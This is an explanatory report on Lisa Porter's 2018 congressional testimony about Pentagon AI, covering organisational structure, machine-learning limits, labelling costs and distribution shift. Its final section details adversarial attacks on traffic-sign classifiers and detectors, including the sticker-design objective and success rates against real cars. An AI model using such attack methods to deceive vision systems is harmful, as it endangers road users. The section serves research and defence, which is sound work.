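# Lisa Porter's December 2018 testimony to Congress on artificial intelligence at the Pentagon

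## The hearing and the Pentagon's division of AI work

On 11 December 2018 Lisa Porter, the second-ranking official in the Pentagon's Research and Engineering office, testified to a US House subcommittee about what artificial intelligence could and could not do for the armed forces. She said that machine learning, the branch of AI behind most of the recent progress, was already useful, but that it needed enormous amounts of hand-prepared data, did badly on unfamiliar material, could not explain its results and was easy to deceive. Dana Deasy, the department's chief information officer, testified with her. His new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) was responsible for putting AI into use across the services.

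Porter's opening remarks and answers are in the official transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications* (2019). Her written statement for the record, *Department of Defense’s Artificial Intelligence Structures, Investments, and Applications* (2018), contains several examples that she did not give aloud.

### The witnesses and the reasons for the hearing

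Porter had spent much of her career funding risky research for the government. According to the Department of Defense biography supplied for the hearing, *Dr. Lisa J. Porter*, she trained in nuclear engineering and applied physics and worked as a programme manager at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research. She was the first director of IARPA, DARPA's counterpart for the intelligence agencies, and later ran the laboratories of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit firm that invests in start-ups for those agencies. At the Pentagon, she and her superior, Michael Griffin, oversaw DARPA, the Defense Innovation Unit and the defence laboratories. Defense One's *The Pentagon's Research Chief and His Deputy Are Resigning* (2020) reported that the two resigned together, effective 10 July 2020, to take up a private-sector opportunity.

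Deasy came from corporate computing. The biography attached to his written statement, *Department of Defense’s Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications* (2018), lists BP and General Motors among his employers. His last post before the Pentagon was at JPMorgan Chase, where he managed more than 40,000 technologists and a budget of over $9 billion.

Congress had taken up military AI that summer, in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019. Elise Stefanik, the New York Republican who chaired the subcommittee, opened by citing two of the act's provisions. In section 238 Congress directed the Secretary of Defense to plan how to develop AI and move it into operational use. In section 1051 it created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body to judge how well the United States was competing. James Langevin of Rhode Island, the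 senior Democrat, recalled telling an industry roundtable in June that he saw "a disjointed, ad hoc approach" in the department's AI policies and programmes. He thought matters had improved since, chiefly through the founding of JAIC, but he wanted to know how Porter's office and Deasy's would divide the work.

The department had nearly 600 AI-related programmes to coordinate, according to C4ISRNET's *DARPA’s new $2 billion initiative for next-level AI*, though Deasy told the subcommittee that some of the work called AI was closer to business analytics. GovAI's *JAIC* traces the idea of a central body to October 2016, when the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, recommended one. Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan established JAIC by a memo of 27 June 2018 and placed it under Deasy.

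The extent of the centre's power is less clear than early coverage suggested. Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) described it as overseeing almost all AI efforts in the services and agencies, leaving them only projects under $15 million. Deasy described a more limited role, in which JAIC would coordinate the projects above $15 million and press them to share tools and follow common standards, but would not control their money or execution. At the time of the hearing, the centre had about 30 people.

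### Machine learning and the limits Porter named

An ordinary computer program follows rules that a programmer has written. In machine learning, the programmer instead supplies examples, called training data, which people have often labelled with the right answers. An algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the numbers in a mathematical model until the model's outputs match the labels. After training on many thousands of photographs marked "truck" or "no truck", the model can sort similar new photographs without anyone having to write down what a truck looks like. But the model contains only the patterns in its examples, and several of the faults on Porter's list follow from this.

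Porter cited face recognition in photographs and voice recognition on phones as successes of AI, and she thought the same methods could pick out objects in drone video or detect threats on computer networks. But she complained of "hype and confusion" about the state of the art, and in her opening remarks she named six limits of the technology. The table lists the examples she gave for each and the remedy she proposed.

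| Limit | Example spoken aloud | Example only in the written statement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial measures of success may not suit military tasks | None | A search for cats compared with a search for missile launchers | JAIC to work out the right measure for each use |
| Training data take enormous human labour to prepare | Workers labelling data in China | The image-labelling campaign led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li | JAIC to improve data preparation; DARPA to develop algorithms that need less data |
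| Performance drops on data unlike the training data | Algorithms trained on internet images, then used on drone or satellite imagery | None | DARPA grants to build physics into machine learning |
| Systems cannot explain what they do | None | None | DARPA's Explainable AI programme |
| Systems need a great deal of processing power | None | None | The High Performance Computing Modernization Program |
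| People can deceive systems on purpose ("adversarial AI") | A stop sign with tape on it | None | DARPA's AI Next campaign |

In her written statement, but not in her remarks, Porter also complained that the department often had no measured benchmark for its existing systems. Without one, she wrote, it could not tell how good an AI replacement had to be or whether the gain would justify the expense.

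### Processing power and the cloud

Porter spent less time on processing power than on any other limit. In both versions of her testimony, she gave one sentence to the problem and one to the remedy, with no figures. For the remedy, she said the High Performance Computing Modernization Program, which provides supercomputing to Pentagon researchers, was designing systems with "ample processing power" for AI on the battlefield.

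A machine-learning system needs computing power for training and then for use. Training runs through the data many times, normally in a data centre. Using the finished model takes far less computing per image, but the computer may have to sit in a vehicle or an aircraft with a poor network connection. Porter's remedy was meant for computing on the battlefield, while Deasy focused mainly on the data centre. He wanted an "enterprise cloud", a pool of storage and computing that the whole department could draw on as needed, because JAIC's projects would have to combine data that the services kept in many places and formats. He called cloud adoption and AI "mutually dependent undertakings". He added that he did not mean a single central repository, since troops at the front would need computing that still worked when the network was damaged.

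Neither witness said how far short the department was. In a 2026 House hearing, printed in Rev's *Military Innovation Hearing*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the department had to win an "AI infrastructure arms race". He put Chinese investment in energy and computing at more than $300 billion and pointed to Iranian strikes on commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Porter was right to list processing power, but her single sentence on it now looks like too little. The strikes also bear on Deasy's case for shared computing, which is convenient but can also be attacked.

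### Near, middle and long term

When Rick Larsen, a Democrat from Washington State, asked how the department would drive innovation without China's top-down control, Porter divided the work by how soon it could be used. JAIC would handle the near-term work, taking methods that already worked and spreading them through the services. Deasy described two kinds of project. JAIC would run "National Mission Initiatives" on problems that several services shared, including predictive maintenance and disaster relief. A single service or agency would run each "Component Mission Initiative" with JAIC's tools and advice.

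The Defense Innovation Unit handled the medium-term work. It has offices in Silicon Valley, Boston and Austin and looks for commercial technology that the military could use within 12 to 24 months. Porter reasoned that private firms had to overcome many of the same faults. A company whose film recommendations make no sense to its customers loses those customers and money, so it has a strong incentive to fix the algorithm. The unit could find such fixes, try them on a small military problem and pass the successful ones to JAIC.

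DARPA, along with the national laboratories and universities, was responsible for long-term work. DARPA's share was the problems that companies would avoid as too hard or irrelevant to their markets. Its director, Steven Walker, had made the same distinction that September. *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes him as promising to take on problems that "offer too little financial return for industry in the short term".

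AI Next was the main funding for this long-term work. Porter told the subcommittee that it came to $2 billion over five years, or roughly $400 million a year, and called that "a reasonable investment level". DARPA's *AI Next* describes a portfolio of some 50 new and existing programmes. For comparison, C4ISRNET put JAIC's expected cost at about $1.7 billion in the coming years.

Porter was proudest of AI Exploration, a fast-moving part of the AI Next campaign. DARPA (2018) promised that its projects would start within three months of an announcement and would establish whether an idea was feasible within 18 months of the award. Porter reported that one round had already produced 16 awards of about a million dollars each within 90 days. Those awards total about $16 million, around 4 per cent of a year's AI Next money, so the speed she praised applied to a small share of the spending.

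The plan depended on offices with different chiefs handing work to each other. DARPA and the Defense Innovation Unit reported to Griffin and Porter, and JAIC reported to Deasy. Deasy expected new technology to flow one way and data and users' complaints to flow back. He wrote that he, Griffin and Porter had "a shared vision" of how this would work.

### A worked example: predicting repairs

The written statement gives one example of a hand-over in progress, the maintenance of the E-3 Sentry, an Air Force radar surveillance aircraft. Mechanics can replace a part on a fixed schedule, which discards parts that still work, or wait until it fails, which grounds the aircraft without warning. In predictive maintenance, an algorithm searches past records for patterns that came before failures and warns the crew when a similar pattern appears.

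The Defense Innovation Unit began with the records. C4ISRNET's *A new artificial intelligence contract to keep planes flying* reports that the California company C3.ai signed a prototype agreement in late 2017 to process them. Robinson (2018), writing as the unit's acting military director in *Machines don't have to break*, called the data "very rudimentary" and mentioned handwritten pilot logs. The unit's director, Michael Brown, told a Senate subcommittee three months after Porter's appearance that testers then compared the algorithm's predictions for each part and sub-part with what had actually happened to it (*Artificial Intelligence Initiatives within the Defense Innovation Unit*, 2019). The comparison showed how accurate the predictions were and where acting on them would save the most money or flying time.

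Brown reported a "potential 28 percent decrease in unscheduled maintenance" across six of the E-3's subsystems, and more than 32 per cent across ten subsystems of the C-5 Galaxy transport. C4ISRNET's *Could these 5 projects transform defense* (2019), which summarises the unit's annual report for 2018, gives the same percentages but says that analysts found they could *predict* 28 per cent of the E-3's unscheduled maintenance. This is a weaker claim, because a correct prediction prevents a breakdown only if the warning comes early enough and the crew has the part and the time to fit it. Brown also gave no rate of false alarms, so it is unclear how many sound parts mechanics would replace unnecessarily. He cited Porter's demand for rigorous measurement with approval, but by her standard these were only promising early figures, as was Robinson's estimate of a potential $186 million in savings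 for the E-3 fleet.

Porter wrote that the unit and JAIC were "now working together" to extend the system to other aircraft and to the Army's Bradley Fighting Vehicle. In Deasy's more cautious account, JAIC would start with H-60 helicopters, for which it had enough data to train algorithms, and move on to other aircraft and vehicles once that project was well under way. For the Bradley, the unit chose another company, Uptake. According to Route Fifty's *AI, analytics drive Army's predictive maintenance* (2019), the software correctly predicted the failure of a major subsystem two weeks after launch, and the first phase ended that September. This early success shows that the method can work on a ground vehicle but gives little indication of how often it misses failures. The E-3 work led in January 2020 to a five-year contract with C3.ai worth up to $95 million. The Defense Innovation Unit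 made the deal, although scaling up was JAIC's job in Porter's scheme.

### What became of the arrangement

JAIC lasted less than four years as a separate body. In a memo of 8 December 2021, the deputy secretary of defense created a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, whose office would succeed JAIC. The follow-up memo, the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), brought the office into operation on 1 February 2022. Its head reported directly to the deputy secretary, so the chief information officer no longer oversaw AI adoption. The chief information officer kept responsibility for the cloud and the networks under the Department of Defense's *Memorandum on Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer*. This put AI adoption and cloud computing, which Deasy had called mutually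 dependent, under separate officials.

On 14 August 2025 the deputy secretary placed CDAO, JAIC's successor, under Research and Engineering, Porter's old office. CDAO (2025) said the move would speed up the spread of AI. But Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had founded JAIC, told Breaking Defense (2025) that taking an organisation away from the deputy secretary sends the force a clear message: "This isn’t a priority." Andrew Mapes, CDAO's acting second-in-command, replied in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that unified leadership let the office "move much more quickly".

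The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem* records that early in 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put the Defense Innovation Unit under the same chief as JAIC's successor and DARPA ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). That May the chief, Emil Michael, under secretary for research and engineering, confirmed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026) that all three were "under my leadership", which put one official in charge of near-, middle- and long-term work. Michael also reported that 1.4 million of the department's 3 million members had used its generative AI tools, up from 80,000. These figures give Mapes some support over Shanahan, but they count users rather than results, and commercial AI improved so much in the same period that it is hard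 to tell how much the reorganisation contributed.

On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office, following a presidential order on terminology. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reported the department's assurance that existing programmes would continue without interruption. Later that month, Vincent's *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) reported that the office's website named only its two most senior officials, and that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was running Maven Smart System, the department's main command-and-control software.

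## Missile launchers and satellite images: choosing the measure and the training data

Porter's first point to the subcommittee was that the Pentagon had to measure an AI system's performance in a way that suited the task. Her written statement compared two searches. Someone searching the web for pictures of cats wants every result to contain a cat, but does not mind if the search misses many other cat pictures. An analyst searching satellite images for missile launchers can tolerate some false alarms but does not want to miss a launcher.

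### Precision and recall

Engineers express the difference with two measures. Precision is the share of the items a system reports that are what the user was looking for. Recall is the share of the items the user was looking for that the system finds.

precision = correct reports ÷ all reports

recall = correct reports ÷ all the items there were to find

Suppose that an analyst has 10,000 satellite images, of which 100 show a launcher, and can choose between two systems.

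| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Images reported | 50 | 300 |
| Launchers found | 49 | 95 |
| Launchers missed | 51 | 5 |
| False alarms | 1 | 205 |
| Precision | 98% | 32% |
| Recall | 49% | 95% |
| Share of all images classified correctly | 99.5% | 97.9% |

The last row shows what most people mean by accuracy, which is misleading here. System A scores best on it despite missing half the launchers. A system that never reported a launcher would still score 99 per cent, because 99 per cent of the images contain none.

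System A is better for cats. It is also better for a military task in which every report triggers an expensive response, such as diverting an aircraft to take a closer look, provided that another source is likely to find the launchers it misses. System B is better for Porter's analyst. Moving from A to B finds 46 more launchers and adds 204 false alarms, or about 4.4 false alarms for each extra launcher. B is therefore the better choice when missing a launcher is more than 4.4 times as bad as having to check a false alarm.

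If an analyst needs two minutes to check an image, System B's reports take ten hours to check and System A's take less than two. Looking through all 10,000 images would take 333 hours, so even System B saves nearly all of the work. But because two in three of System B's reports are false alarms, analysts may start to check them carelessly, and then the analyst and the system together will find fewer than 95 launchers.

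Precision also depends on how rare the target is. If only 10 of the 10,000 images showed a launcher and System B made errors at the same rates as before, it would find nine or ten launchers and raise about 207 false alarms. Its recall would still be about 95 per cent, but its precision would fall from 32 to about 4 per cent. A supplier's precision figure from a test set full of launchers is therefore a poor guide to the system's precision in a search of open desert, where launchers are rare.

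Systems A and B could be the same program with different settings. Most classifiers give each image a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the program reports it. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Porter wrote that she would not get the performance she needed unless she optimised the algorithm for the proper measure. Changing the threshold on a commercial product might achieve much of this with little work. That is not enough for a weak model, which might have to report half the images to reach 95 per cent recall. Her contrast also fits search engines better than commerce in general, since a bank loses money on the fraud it fails to detect.

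### Setting the target before spending the money

Porter treated the choice of measure and the level of performance required as separate decisions. The required level depends on how well the present method works, and she complained that the department had often not measured this. If analysts without software find 90 of the 100 launchers, System A would do worse than they do and System B would find five more. If they find only 60, System B would find 35 more. Nobody can tell whether System B is worth its price until someone tests the analysts.

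A useful target needs two numbers, such as recall of at least 90 per cent with no more than 300 reports per 10,000 images, because either alone is too easy to reach. A system that reports every image has perfect recall, and one that reports only its highest-scoring image will probably have perfect precision. Setting both numbers in advance also prevents a supplier from picking the more flattering one afterwards. The 28 per cent reported for the E-3's unscheduled maintenance is in effect a recall figure without a precision figure.

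### What it took to label ImageNet

Porter used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that has strongly influenced computer vision, to show how much labour training data require. She wrote that Fei-Fei Li had led an "arduous two-year data labeling campaign" in which over 50,000 workers from 167 countries produced about 15 million labelled images.

ImageNet's categories come from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. In her talk *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, Li (2010) described how her team collected candidate pictures for each category from internet search engines, using synonyms and translations to find more. Most of the candidates were wrong. In the mammal categories, an average of only 26 per cent showed the right animal, ranging from 80 per cent for the bottlenose dolphin to 1 per cent for the fanaloka, a small carnivore from Madagascar.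 For domestic cats, the figure was 59 per cent, well below the perfect precision in Porter's example. But the team gathered tens of thousands of pictures for the most popular animals, and the first page of search results would probably have been more accurate.

People then had to throw out the wrong pictures. Li estimated that there would be 40,000 categories with 10,000 pictures each, and that three people would have to check each picture. At two pictures a second, this comes to about 19 years of nonstop work. In the summer of 2008 the team discovered Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. Workers read a definition and clicked on the pictures that matched it. Because some workers did not read or understand the definition, the team added a quiz.

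Several workers voted on each picture, with more votes for harder categories. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), a good consensus might require five people for Burmese cats but far fewer for cats in general. The team first measured agreement on a sample from each category, then collected votes on each remaining picture until confidence in the answer was high enough.

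Porter's figures are close to the ImageNet team's own. *Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017) reports 49,000 workers from 167 countries and 15 million images, and dates the crowdsourced work to 2007–2010. Stanford Engineering gave figures of almost 50,000 workers and two and a half years. Porter's "over 50,000" may come from the slides of an earlier talk by Li, published by Microsoft (2013), which list "50K+" workers and 14 million images. Her figure of two years is a fair description of the busiest period, since ImageNet grew from no images in July 2008 to 11 million in April 2010.

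She was also largely right about the results. ImageNet's organisers ran a yearly competition in which a program made five guesses about each photograph and failed if none was correct. Li and Deng reported that the best error rate fell from 28 per cent in 2010 to 3 per cent in 2016, and that a human competitor had scored 5.1 per cent. But they credited neural networks and graphics processors as well as the data. They also noted that most researchers still trained on only about a million of the 15 million images. The competition used this smaller set, and the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that people often confuse it with the whole. The typical system of 2018 therefore needed far fewer labels than Porter's figure suggests, though labelling a million images by hand is still a lot of work.

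For the Pentagon, the cost of each label matters as much as the number of labels. Almost anyone can recognise a cat, so Li's team could ask strangers to label images and take a vote. Recognising a launcher under camouflage netting takes a trained analyst, and if the image is secret, the work can't be sent to an online marketplace. Three months after Porter's appearance, Peter Highnam, DARPA's deputy director, told a Senate subcommittee that collecting, labelling and vetting training data was "prohibitively costly and time-consuming" (Highnam, 2019, *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*).

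### Why a good photograph classifier can fail on satellite images

Porter added that algorithms trained on ImageNet did well on similar pictures but poorly on other kinds, such as satellite imagery. Researchers call the cause distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it meets in use. Training reduces the model's average error on pictures from one source. Nothing in the procedure keeps the error low on pictures from another source, and the damage is simply the difference between the two:

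loss from the shift = error on the new pictures − error on pictures like the training data

Developers normally test a model on pictures they held back from the training collection. This test measures only the last term, so a model can pass it easily and still fail in the field.

Internet photographs differ from satellite images in ways that affect a model. People usually photograph a truck from beside it, with the truck upright and filling much of the frame. In a satellite image, the same truck is a small rectangle among hundreds of other objects. It may point in any direction, and haze or snow may change its colours. A model that recognises trucks by their wheels and windscreens has little information to use. The mix of objects can also change even when each object looks the same, as happened with System B when launchers became ten times rarer.

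DARPA had described this problem in July 2018, when it launched a programme on training models with fewer labels. It said that a change in a room's acoustics or a microphone's sensors could force engineers to retrain a speech recognition system on entirely new data, and that adapting a model could take almost as much time and energy as building one from scratch.

Porter said that internet-trained algorithms "will generally underperform" on satellite images, but she gave no measurements in her spoken or written testimony. How much they underperform depends heavily on how engineers adapt them. Engineers can apply an ImageNet model to satellite images unchanged, which risks poor results. More often they keep what the model has learned about edges, textures and shapes and train it further on labelled overhead images. Several organisations had already built a dataset for this purpose, SpaceNet,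 which Li and Deng listed in 2017 among the datasets that followed ImageNet. Distribution shift therefore mostly added expense, because each new kind of imagery needed its own labels, which increased the human labour Porter had complained about.

### DARPA's attempt to need fewer labels

Stefanik asked Porter about the "race for data". Porter replied that the answer could not be "just about labelling data" and that the United States also had to develop algorithms that needed less labelled data. DARPA's programme for this was Learning with Less Labels, launched that July. According to DARPA's *Learning with Less Labeling*, the programme aimed to cut the labelled data needed to build a model by a factor of at least a million, and to let engineers adapt a model to a new environment with only tens or hundreds of labelled examples. Researchers would also try to prove mathematically how far they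 could reduce the need for labelled data.

The factor of a million is less precise than it sounds. In its launch announcement, DARPA said that models typically needed one billion to ten billion labelled examples, and that the programme would cut this to between one thousand and ten thousand. But ImageNet had only 15 million images, and most researchers used a million of them. Dividing by a million would leave 15 images from the full collection, which had some 22,000 categories, and one image from the smaller set. The goal for adapting models was more realistic and would have helped the Pentagon more. With a hundred labelled examples per task, a few analysts could prepare a model for a new sensor in an afternoon.

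The Department of Defense's *Learning with Less Labeling* (2023) still described the same goals in March 2023, and DARPA has since closed the programme.

### Building physics into machine learning

When Langevin asked for more detail on learning from less data, Porter cited AI Exploration and its 16 quick awards. She said the researchers were trying to "bring some physics into machine learning" so that systems would need less data and be less brittle.

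Porter appears to have treated two DARPA schemes as one. The call for physics projects, DARPA's *The Physics of Artificial Intelligence (PAI)*, opened on 6 July 2018 under an older fast-track scheme named Disruptioneering. AI Exploration did not exist until 20 July, when DARPA announced it in *Accelerating the Exploration of Promising Artificial Intelligence Concepts* (2018), which named Disruptioneering as the new scheme's model. The first numbered topic under AI Exploration, in DARPA's *Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction (ASKE)* (2018), concerned automated knowledge discovery. The mistake hardly affects Porter's argument about speed, since the two schemes worked in much the same way. Her figure of a million dollars per award also fits the physics call, which set that sum as the maximum for each project. Route Fifty's *DARPA wants AI with baked-in physics knowledge* (2018) had reported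 a million dollars as the total for the whole programme.

The idea behind the call was that a model need not learn from examples what scientists already know. One common method adds a penalty to the quantity that training reduces:

total error = mismatch with the data + λ × violation of the physical law

Here λ is a number the designer chooses to set how strictly the model must obey the law. If a model predicts the path of a falling object, the penalty rules out paths that break the law of gravity, so the few measurements available only have to narrow down the remaining paths. Designers can also build knowledge into the structure of the model. For example, a launcher seen from above is still a launcher when the image is rotated by 90 degrees, so a network with this symmetry built in does not need separate examples of launchers pointing north and east. DARPA encouraged applicants to use such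 symmetries and named satellite and radar image processing among the possible applications. It also told them to compare their systems quantitatively with current practice, including on data outside the training set.

The projects that became public addressed other problems. The University at Buffalo's *DARPA awards UB engineers $1 million to ‘teach’ physics to AI systems* (January 2019) announced a grant for a drone project. Rahul Rai, the project's leader, wanted a drone to avoid birds by using a model of how they fly. He expected a system combining this kind of model with machine learning to need less data than a purely data-driven one. Alsop's *DARPA selects PARC and University at Buffalo for physics of AI research* (2019) named the Palo Alto Research Center as Buffalo's partner. The two institutions later published *A physics-aware learning architecture with input transfer networks for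 predictive modeling*, on joining a simplified physics model to a learned one. *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations* (2019), on finding a physical system's equations from measurements, acknowledges funding from the same Disruptioneering announcement.

One project reached the field. SC Solutions, an engineering company, worked with Neotek Energy on a network that combined a simple physical model of an oil reservoir with readings from sensors in the wells. SC Solutions reported a "significant improvement" in oil extraction over a baseline method but gave no figures. Its system also calculated how uncertain the model was and signalled when the reservoir had changed enough that the model needed retraining. This would also be valuable in a satellite system, because analysts who know that the imagery has changed can stop trusting the results.

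DARPA's investment was small, and there is little evidence that it succeeded. The agency's own summary of the finished programme, DARPA's *Physics of Artificial Intelligence*, gives its aims but no results. The wider field did well, and by 2022 there was enough work for Hao, Liu and colleagues to survey it by task, type of physical knowledge and method in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning*. They called the combination of physics and machine learning a "prevailing paradigm". It is best suited to tasks with a known physical mechanism, such as modelling fluid flow or controlling machines. Physics can help describe how light reaches a satellite, but it is little help in identifying which vehicles are missile launchers.

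Unfamiliar data remain difficult even where physics helps most. In March 2026 the National Training and Simulation Association reported on aerospace companies' use of physics-based AI models in design. Such a model could probably simulate a variation on a familiar winglet very accurately, because companies have decades of data on winglets. Turner, one of the people interviewed, thought the "real test" was a scenario outside the training data, where an error rate of about four per cent "would be astounding".

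### Learning without hand-made labels

The need for hand labelling fell mainly for another reason. Li and Deng had quoted a 2017 finding that performance on vision tasks rose "linearly with orders of magnitude" of training data. Going from one million images to ten million therefore helps about as much as going from ten million to a hundred million, but at a fixed price per label, the second step costs ten times as much.

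Developers got past the need to label images by hand by training on pictures that nobody had labelled for the purpose. They can hide part of an image and train a model to fill it in, using the hidden part as the correct answer. They can also train a model to match pictures with the captions that already accompany them on the web. In both cases the model learns a lot about what things look like before it is trained on any hand-made labels, and engineers can then adapt it to a particular task with a much smaller labelled set. Porter was right that the field had to move beyond hand labelling, but she had hoped to use less data, and the solution used far more.

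AI now also helps people label data. In 2017 Li and Deng had defended human labelling, arguing that machine-made datasets could only be as good as the best algorithms of the time. *DALL* (2026) describes a system in which people share the work with software but still decide which labels are correct. The user writes rules that label many items at once, the software picks out ambiguous or conflicting items for the user to check, and a language model suggests improvements to the rules. In a test with volunteers, labels were more accurate when the software picked out ambiguous items than when users relied on rules alone. Participants reported that the language model's suggestions often let them correct labels in batches, with less manual effort.

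Porter's warning about satellite images has probably held up better than her warning about labour. The web contains many aerial and satellite photographs, so a model trained on it learns from far more of them than one trained on ImageNet, and the drop in performance on ordinary colour images from above is likely to be smaller than in 2018. Radar images and pictures from secret sensors are much rarer online, and a model's performance on holiday photographs is a poor guide to how it will do on them.

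The Pentagon still needs labelled images, though more for testing systems than for training them. If a system finds 95 of 100 launchers in a test, its true recall is plausibly between about 89 and 98 per cent. If the test has only 20 pictures of launchers and the system finds 19, the range widens to about 76 to 99 per cent, which is too wide to show whether the system meets a target of 90 per cent.

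## The taped stop sign: systems that can be fooled and cannot explain themselves

According to the House Armed Services Committee's transcript, Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, asked Porter what DARPA would do with the $2 billion for AI Next. She replied that some of it would go to research on adversarial AI, or deliberate deception. She said a team at Berkeley had put tape on stop signs, which an AI system then read as 45 mph speed limit signs. So many people were publishing tricks of this kind, she said, that it was "almost a game now".

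### What the stop-sign team did

The experiment appears in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues. Only two of the nine authors worked at Berkeley. The others came from the universities of Michigan and Washington, Stony Brook University and Samsung Research America. The "tape" was a set of black and white stickers in a pattern that a program had calculated for one particular classifier. Strips of tape placed at random would probably not have fooled it.

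The team built that classifier itself from a public collection of American road signs. It sorted pictures into 17 common types of sign with 91 per cent accuracy. A second classifier, trained on German signs with American stop signs swapped in, reached 95.7 per cent. To design the stickers, the program searched for the pattern with the lowest total of three quantities:

λ × size of the alteration + printing error + average error in reaching "Speed Limit 45"

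The number λ sets how much weight the program gives to keeping the alterations small. The printing error rises when the pattern uses colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The program averaged the last quantity over many pictures of the sign, taken at different distances, at different angles and in different light, so that one set of stickers would work in all those conditions. It also confined the changes to patches that a passer-by might take for graffiti. The method required full access to the classifier's internal numbers.

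The researchers photographed the altered sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. They then filmed it with a smartphone mounted on a car moving at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame. The table gives the share of images that each classifier labelled with the speed limit the team had chosen (45 for the American classifier and 80 for the German one).

| Alteration | Classifier | Fixed positions | Moving car |
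|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers shaped like graffiti words | American | 66.7% | Not tested |
| Black and white stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

Some of the successes were narrow. When the sign was photographed from five feet away at an angle of 45 degrees, the American classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 37 per cent and "Stop" 31 per cent. The researchers also cropped every picture to the sign by hand. When they cropped more randomly, the classifier read the stickered sign as the chosen speed limit in about 70 per cent of cases, although it still failed to recognise the stop sign in about 90 per cent.

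Porter described the result correctly, but her phrase "the AI system" suggests something closer to a working car than to the classifier the team tested, which was given hand-cropped pictures. DARPA went further two months later, when it described the fooled system as machine learning "used by a self-driving car", although the team had not tested any such car.

### Why small changes can alter a classification

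A classifier calculates a score for each label and picks the highest-scoring label. In the simplest kind, the score is a weighted sum of the brightness of every pixel. The stop-sign classifiers used images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 in all. Suppose every weight is either +1 or −1 and someone changes each pixel by one unit of brightness. If the changes are random, their effects mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 32 units (the square root of 1,024). An attacker who knows the weights can brighten the pixels with positive weights and darken the rest. Every change then pushes the score in the same direction, so it moves by 1,024 units.

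A neural network combines pixels in a more complicated way, but an attacker can still calculate which direction to change each one. Stickers use the same idea but change fewer pixels by larger amounts. These changes are small only in that a driver would still see a stop sign.

Ordinary testing rarely reveals the weakness. Lu, Sibai and colleagues pointed out in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that misleading images must be rare among normal photographs, or the classifier would do badly on its tests. Yet a deliberate search finds one close to almost any photograph. Lu and colleagues pictured "bubbles" or "tubes" of wrong labels running through the space of possible images. A high score on photographs held back for testing is therefore weak evidence that a system will withstand an opponent.

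### From a cropped photograph to a car

Lu and colleagues did not think that the stop-sign team had shown a danger to traffic. A classifier labels a picture that is mostly sign, but a car needs a detector, which must first find the sign in a whole street scene. Lu's group ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the team's photographs and videos, and both found the altered signs about as well as the real ones.

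They offered several reasons. Cropping and resizing the pictures had removed most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector draws its box around a sign imprecisely, so the stickers land in a slightly different place each time. It also works with more pixels, so the attacker has to outweigh more of the sign. In an earlier paper, *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), the same group had printed altered signs, simulated a car driving past them, and found it hard to fool a detector. They claimed only that nobody had fooled one, not that it was impossible.

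Within a year, the stop-sign team had moved from making systems misread the sign to making them fail to detect it. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) used a program to design stickers and posters that would hide the sign from the detector YOLO. The program reduced the highest stop-sign probability that YOLO gave anywhere in the scene, while varying the sign's size and position. The stickers hid the sign in 85 per cent of video frames indoors and 63.5 per cent outdoors. A poster designed for YOLO also hid the sign from another detector, Faster R-CNN, in 85.9 per cent of frames indoors but only 40.2 per cent outdoors.

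These tests went up to 30 feet, which a car at 20 mph covers in about a second. A working system would normally have seen the sign well before that, and the team left moving vehicles to later research. When Porter testified, researchers had fooled detectors but had not yet reported fooling a commercial car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) was the first such report, and it describes altered, printed signs that consistently misled one car's recognition system on the road.

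In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how far that result extended to other cars, using four recent models from popular brands. They tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from the cars with three published methods, including the stop-sign team's. Since they could not see inside the cars' software, they designed the stickers to fool publicly available detectors and hoped they would also fool the cars. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 failed in every run. The other two worked every time, both against one model's stop-sign recognition, and one of them used the stop-sign team's method.

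Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars' memory was part of the reason. Three of the four models stored a sign once they had detected it and kept it until they had passed its position, even if the researchers removed the sign for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. To plant a false sign, the attacker has to succeed only once. Suppose that a car gets ten independent looks:

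chance of hiding a real sign, if the attack works in 90% of looks = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

chance of planting a false sign, if the attack works in 10% of looks = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

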